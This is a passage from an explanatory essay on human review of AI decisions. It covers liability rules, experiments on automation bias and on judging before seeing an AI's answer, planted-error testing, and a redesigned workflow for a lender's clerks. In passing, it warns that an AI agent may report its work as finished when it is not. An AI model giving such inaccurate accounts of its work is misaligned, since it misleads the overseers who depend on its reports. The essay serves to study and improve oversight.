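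The manager need not know about each transaction, but must know enough to choose suitable people, oversee them and question what they report. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready. Parts of that assurance only described what the supplier's subcontractors expected to complete. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a British financial regulator, found that he should have questioned the assurance further and fined him £81,620 in 2023. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI agent that reports its work as finished.

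Regulators have to prove that a manager's steps were unreasonable. The government dropped an earlier version that would have made managers prove their steps were reasonable, partly because it was too severe. Cases against individuals have been rare, and a regulator who punishes only one executive may let others off too lightly. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines, but Abarca was the only individual fined. Managers can also respond by collecting memos that show they asked questions, even if they didn't act on the answers.

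### Which strategy suits a reviewer

Different failures at the lender have different cheapest avoiders.

| What goes wrong | Who can prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The agent guesses customers' sex and uses the guess | The developer, by comparing thousands of accounts |
| Reviewers have 96 seconds for each case | The deployer, by hiring more of them or automating less |
| The agent overlooks a letter that explains a missed payment | The reviewer, if they have time to open the file |

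Responsible charge suits decisions that are few and serious, where a competent person can direct the work from the beginning. A clerk with 300 cases a day would have to refuse nearly all of them to comply, and the lender would probably replace the clerk. For such work, liability should move to the companies, with a named executive responsible for the quota and the choice of system.

Making the deployer liable can also give the reviewer more control. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a wrongly frozen account costs a customer $20,000, and that a careful reading costs $10 and catches and corrects four errors in five. If the lender had to pay for each wrong freeze, careful reading would save it money whenever the agent erred in more than one case in 1,600. The lender would then have a financial reason to give its reviewers time and let them overrule the agent. If the agent erred less often,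 the lender could drop individual review and spend the money on testing.

This depends on customers making claims. If only one in ten did, the agent would have to err in more than one case in 160 for the lender to profit from careful reading. Regulators' fines would have to make up for the missing claims, especially for harms too small to be worth a lawsuit.

If nobody near the decision were liable, strange cases might go unreported. A company learns about such a case only if the person looking at it reports it, and a person with nothing at stake may not bother. Personal liability can also make it easier to refuse. An engineer can tell an impatient client that they would lose their licence for sealing the plans, and the client cannot easily find an honest engineer who will say otherwise. A clerk who is not personally liable cannot make that argument when objecting to a freeze, and a manager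 can answer that the company is taking the risk anyway.

Reviewers should therefore keep some personal duties, limited to what they can do. It is fair to discipline a clerk who ignores a letter they had time to read, records a review that never happened or hides a known fault. But the clerk should not be liable for a bias that only the developer could have found.

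## Tests of better ways to organise human review

What a reviewer can do depends largely on how the organisation arranges the work. Researchers have tested several arrangements meant to make review more careful, with mixed results.

### How much depends on the person

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort human review arrangements by how often a person can contribute to a decision and whether the contribution can change the result. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that pauses to send a question to an outside source, the oracle, and then continues with the answer. In an AI system, the oracle is the person. They count a question as real only if different answers could lead to different results, other than an emergency stop.

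| Arrangement | Real questions | Example: planning a drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, so the person can only stop the process | The software proposes one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver picks from several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The software asks about the purpose and timing of the trip, and may suggest a train |

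In computability theory, endpoint action corresponds to a "many-one reduction", in which a program sends one query to an oracle (a source of answers) and returns the answer as its result. Involved interaction corresponds to a "Turing reduction", in which the program can keep sending queries. The second method can solve more problems with the same oracle, so Chiodo and colleagues think a person can contribute more when the system queries them throughout.

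The lender's clerk, who can only approve or block a freeze, is doing trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues classify the lenders that relied on SCHUFA's scores the same way. The lenders' staff looked only at a score, which software could do for them, even though they seemed to make the final choice.

The mathematics leaves out human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one question with 1,048,576 options, but no driver could choose from such a list. A person with a real choice may also lack what they need to make it. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm system, which did not use AI, sent the word "fire" but not the exact location to an employee on his third day in the job. A guard had to check before anyone called the fire brigade. He climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than half an hour passed before the call.

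Interacting more with an AI doesn't necessarily give reviewers more influence over the decision. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment talked with their agent for about an hour, and coin flips still determined most of their choices. Chiodo and colleagues say long exchanges also make it harder to tell whose contribution caused a failure. A reviewer who writes down a judgment before seeing the AI's answer at least leaves a clear record of their contribution.

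### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for making reviewers think about a case before they can rely on the AI. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had worked this way, and Colorado's rules give employers a reason to adopt the practice.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested when to show people an AI's recommendation. The participants were 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, all German-speaking. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation first. The others gave their own answer and could change it after seeing the recommendation.

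The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests. In fact, they had edited its recommendations so that it got nine of the first ten recordings right, then six, then five, then none. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%, and those who judged first scored 52%. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so participants were right only when they disagreed with it. The group that judged first therefore accepted wrong advice 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

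This group's initial answers, given before they saw the AI's, were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so many of them must have had the right answer and dropped it after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes.

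The trial is stronger evidence that judging first does not help than that it does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the gap between 65% and 52% could be due to chance. The AI also deteriorated much faster than most real systems would, and there was no patient to examine. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

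The first answers may be more useful to the hospital than to the doctor who gives them. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 90% accurate, they would disagree with it on 30% of recordings. If its accuracy fell to 50%, they would disagree on 50%, and if it was always wrong, on 75%. Someone comparing a few hundred first answers with the AI's could see that it was failing, even if hardly any doctors noticed.

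### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A reviewer can also get help from an AI without seeing its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which an AI assistant had low confidence. When the assistant's judgment was right, people who saw only the evidence it had found were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without that help. When its judgment was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference (64.0% against 61.5%). Every other kind of help tested either failed to improve accuracy when the AI was right or reduced it when the AI was wrong.

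An explanation is less neutral than evidence because it is an argument for the AI's answer. DHInsights reports on a study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions. The study found that explaining the AI's recommendation might sometimes do more harm than good.

Companies often send a person only the cases the AI is unsure about, because human judgment should add most there. But it adds less if the person also sees the AI's guess. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an unsure model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion in 61% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong.

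Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns rulings that courts make when a defendant does not respond. The AI gave a recommendation on each legal requirement, and reviewers caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice. Dividing the decision into requirements may have helped, since checking whether a document is missing is easier than checking whether a whole judgment is right.

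### Telling reviewers when to doubt the AI

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer needs to know how far to trust it. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. Each participant made 40 predictions and got feedback after each one. One group worked alone. The other four saw the answers of an AI that was right 80% of the time, with different information about its reliability from group to group.

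In half of the cases where the AI was wrong, the researchers made sure the information about the case gave fair warning, with a reliability figure below 80%. In the other half, the information was falsely reassuring. The last two columns compare the odds of following the wrong answer for people who saw this information with the odds for people who saw only the AI's answer.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Odds of following a wrong answer, fair warning | Odds of following a wrong answer, false reassurance |
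|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Overall accuracy helped little because it is the same for every case. Information about the particular case helped more, but people followed it even when it was wrong. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article that draws on this experiment, recommends showing accuracy on similar cases in medicine and calls it especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The experiment's results do not support this very well. In those cases, people who saw this figure followed the AI more often than people who saw only its answer, and slightly less often than people who saw its confidence,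 though the second difference could be chance.

How an organisation presents an AI's reliability also matters. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), confidence scores and questions from the AI each helped people decide when to follow it. Charts of its past performance probably led people to rely on it more, even when it was wrong.

### Real choices and the feeling of responsibility

An AI can also rule out bad options and leave the rest to the reviewer. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) asked 274 people to watch over a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, the AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available. It never removed the correct action in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to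 a crash.

People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Accuracy was also higher with one action than with more, but people with two did no better than people with six.

How responsible someone feels is therefore a poor guide to how much control they have. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding "pseudo-choices", options that look real but cannot help. If a lender's software offered its clerk "freeze now" and "freeze at noon", the clerk might feel responsible for the freeze without being able to prevent it. The experiment also raises the question of why to involve a person at all if people do best when the AI leaves them nothing to decide.

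### What reviewers are accountable for

Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow a wrong instruction from the machine. Skitka's *Automation* measured both mistakes in 80 students who did simulated flying tasks, half of them with an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right. They still handled 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the other students, because the aid was usually right.

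Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. The effect depended on what students were accountable for. They showed less bias if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Cigna's scorecards, by contrast, counted how many cases a doctor had cleared.

Accountability has worked in some other experiments but not all. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. They made more mistakes with a decision aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable they held pilots on simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance.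 Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation performed better, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

Accountability could give the students a reason to check the flying aid because they had accurate gauges to compare it with. A clerk who has only a risk score has nothing to check it against, so accountability could not help in the same way.

### Planting errors

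Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. The screener learns soon afterwards whether they caught the fake. The same method works for AI review, and Anthropic used it by inserting dangerous commands into its testers' sessions.

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, advises executives to plant known errors, measure how many their reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. This is a commentator's advice, not a research finding, but planting errors would let an organisation measure how often its reviewers catch them, which it cannot learn from override rates or training certificates.

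The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also helps to estimate how many real errors they miss. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and find 40 real ones in a month, there were probably about 50 real errors, and the reviewers missed about ten. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. An organisation can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so its estimate of missed errors will usually be too low.

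Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. Feedback about them has to be explicit. The doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* saw how every patient fared and still mostly failed to learn that the AI's labels were meaningless. After a planted error, the software can show the reviewer that the proposal was wrong and which fact in the file contradicted it.

A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so the organisation also has to count how often reviewers reject good proposals. It should be cautious about judging individuals, because a reviewer who catches 32 of 40 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 65% to 90%.

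### Redesigning a day with 300 files

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for dividing up oversight. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they separate at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The framework came out of discussions among researchers from several fields, and nobody has yet shown that organisations that use it have fewer accidents. Still, it suggests that the lender is wrong to expect one clerk to provide all three layers in 96 seconds per file.

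Suppose that 24 of the clerk's 300 daily proposals are for freezes or debt collection, and the other 276 are for reminders and similar steps that the lender can easily undo. At ten minutes per file, the clerk could spend six hours as follows.

| Files | Number | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed freezes and debt collections | 24 | 240 |
| Random sample of the minor proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Planted errors | 2 | 20 |
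| Total | 36 | 360 |

The other two hours are for breaks, notes and calls to customers. The remaining 266 minor proposals take effect without the clerk's signature.

Reviewers read only a random sample of the minor proposals because mistakes in them do little harm. In the earlier calculation, where a wrong freeze costs $20,000, reading a proposed freeze costs $10 and prevents an average of $160 of harm. If a wrong reminder does $20 of harm, reading a proposed reminder prevents an average of 16 cents of harm. The sample is meant to show whether the minor proposals are getting worse and to catch any that turn out not to be minor.

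If 150 of the 300 proposals were serious, the lender would need five clerks for this plan or would have to freeze fewer accounts. It should not shorten the reading time to avoid doing either.

For each file, the clerk first sees the payment history, the customer's letters and the account notes, but not the agent's proposal or summary. The clerk writes down a decision and the main reason. The proposal then appears, with the agent's accuracy on similar accounts. The clerk can switch to the agent's answer only by pointing to a fact in the file that they had missed. If the clerk and the agent still disagree, a second clerk decides without seeing either answer, and the account stays open until then.

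This will not completely hide the agent's recommendation. Most files in the queue are proposed freezes, so a clerk can guess it. Adding some accounts that the agent left alone would make guessing harder but take more time.

The clerk also needs some power over the system. After finding the same fault in three files, they can pause all proposals of that type, and a manager who has no collection targets must investigate before the agent resumes making them. The lender's analysts also compare outcomes across thousands of accounts every month to look for biases that can't be seen in a single file.

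Overrides must not count against a clerk's pay or targets, and there should be no quota for them, since a quota would encourage fake ones. The lender judges clerks on the accuracy of their decisions, not on speed or how often they agree with the agent. It measures accuracy with planted errors and second readings of a sample of both approvals and rejections.

The lender needs a comparison to find out whether the whole arrangement works. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The lender could have clerks decide a random share of the serious files without seeing a proposal, and have a senior panel establish the right answers later. If clerks did better without the agent's proposals, the proposals would be doing harm.

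Some of these choices have much better support than others.

| Choice | Support |
|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the proposal | Experiments disagree about whether it improves decisions, but the first answers can reveal a failing AI |
| See the evidence before the verdict | One experiment, on fact-checking |
| See the agent's accuracy on similar accounts | One experiment with lay people, in which misleading figures made them follow wrong answers more often |
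| Judge clerks on accuracy | Experiments with students, though accountability had no clear effect on pilots |
| Use planted errors | Good reason to think they measure detection, less evidence that they improve it |
| Read serious files for ten minutes and sample the rest | Reasoning from assumed costs, which the lender should replace with its own |
| Let clerks pause the agent, and protect overrides | Reasoning from cases such as naviHealth, with no experiment behind it |

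The experiments also lasted about an hour, whereas a clerk would do this work for years, so a lender should try the plan with a few clerks before relying on it.

### When to remove the reviewer

Even a careful reviewer can make a good system worse by overturning correct proposals. Let e be the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of mistakes only when

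e × d > (1 − e) × f.

If the AI is wrong once in 100 proposals and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, f has to be below about 0.8% for review to reduce the total number of mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly overturned one correct proposal in 100 would add more mistakes than they removed. Such a reviewer could still be worthwhile for freezes, because leaving a risky account open for a few days usually does much less harm than wrongly freezing somebody's money, but would make little sense for reminders.

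In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time, while participants who could overrule it scored 81%. In the later blocks, when the AI was failing, they did better than it did. A hospital that removed its doctors from this task would have gained accuracy at first and then lost much more, unless somebody was monitoring the AI and could switch it off.

Removing the reviewer is better when mistakes are small or easy to reverse, and when reviewers have no independent basis for judging the decision or still miss most planted errors after getting enough time and information. The deployer should then openly answer for the results by telling customers that software made the decision, compensating them for errors without asking which employee was careless, and giving them access to someone who can reverse it. Article 22 of the GDPR limits this option in the EU.

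If mistakes are serious and reviewers cannot catch them, removing the reviewer would end the pretence of oversight but would not prevent the mistakes. The lender should instead remove the agent from that decision and have a person make it from the file, even if the lender can then consider far fewer freezes a day.
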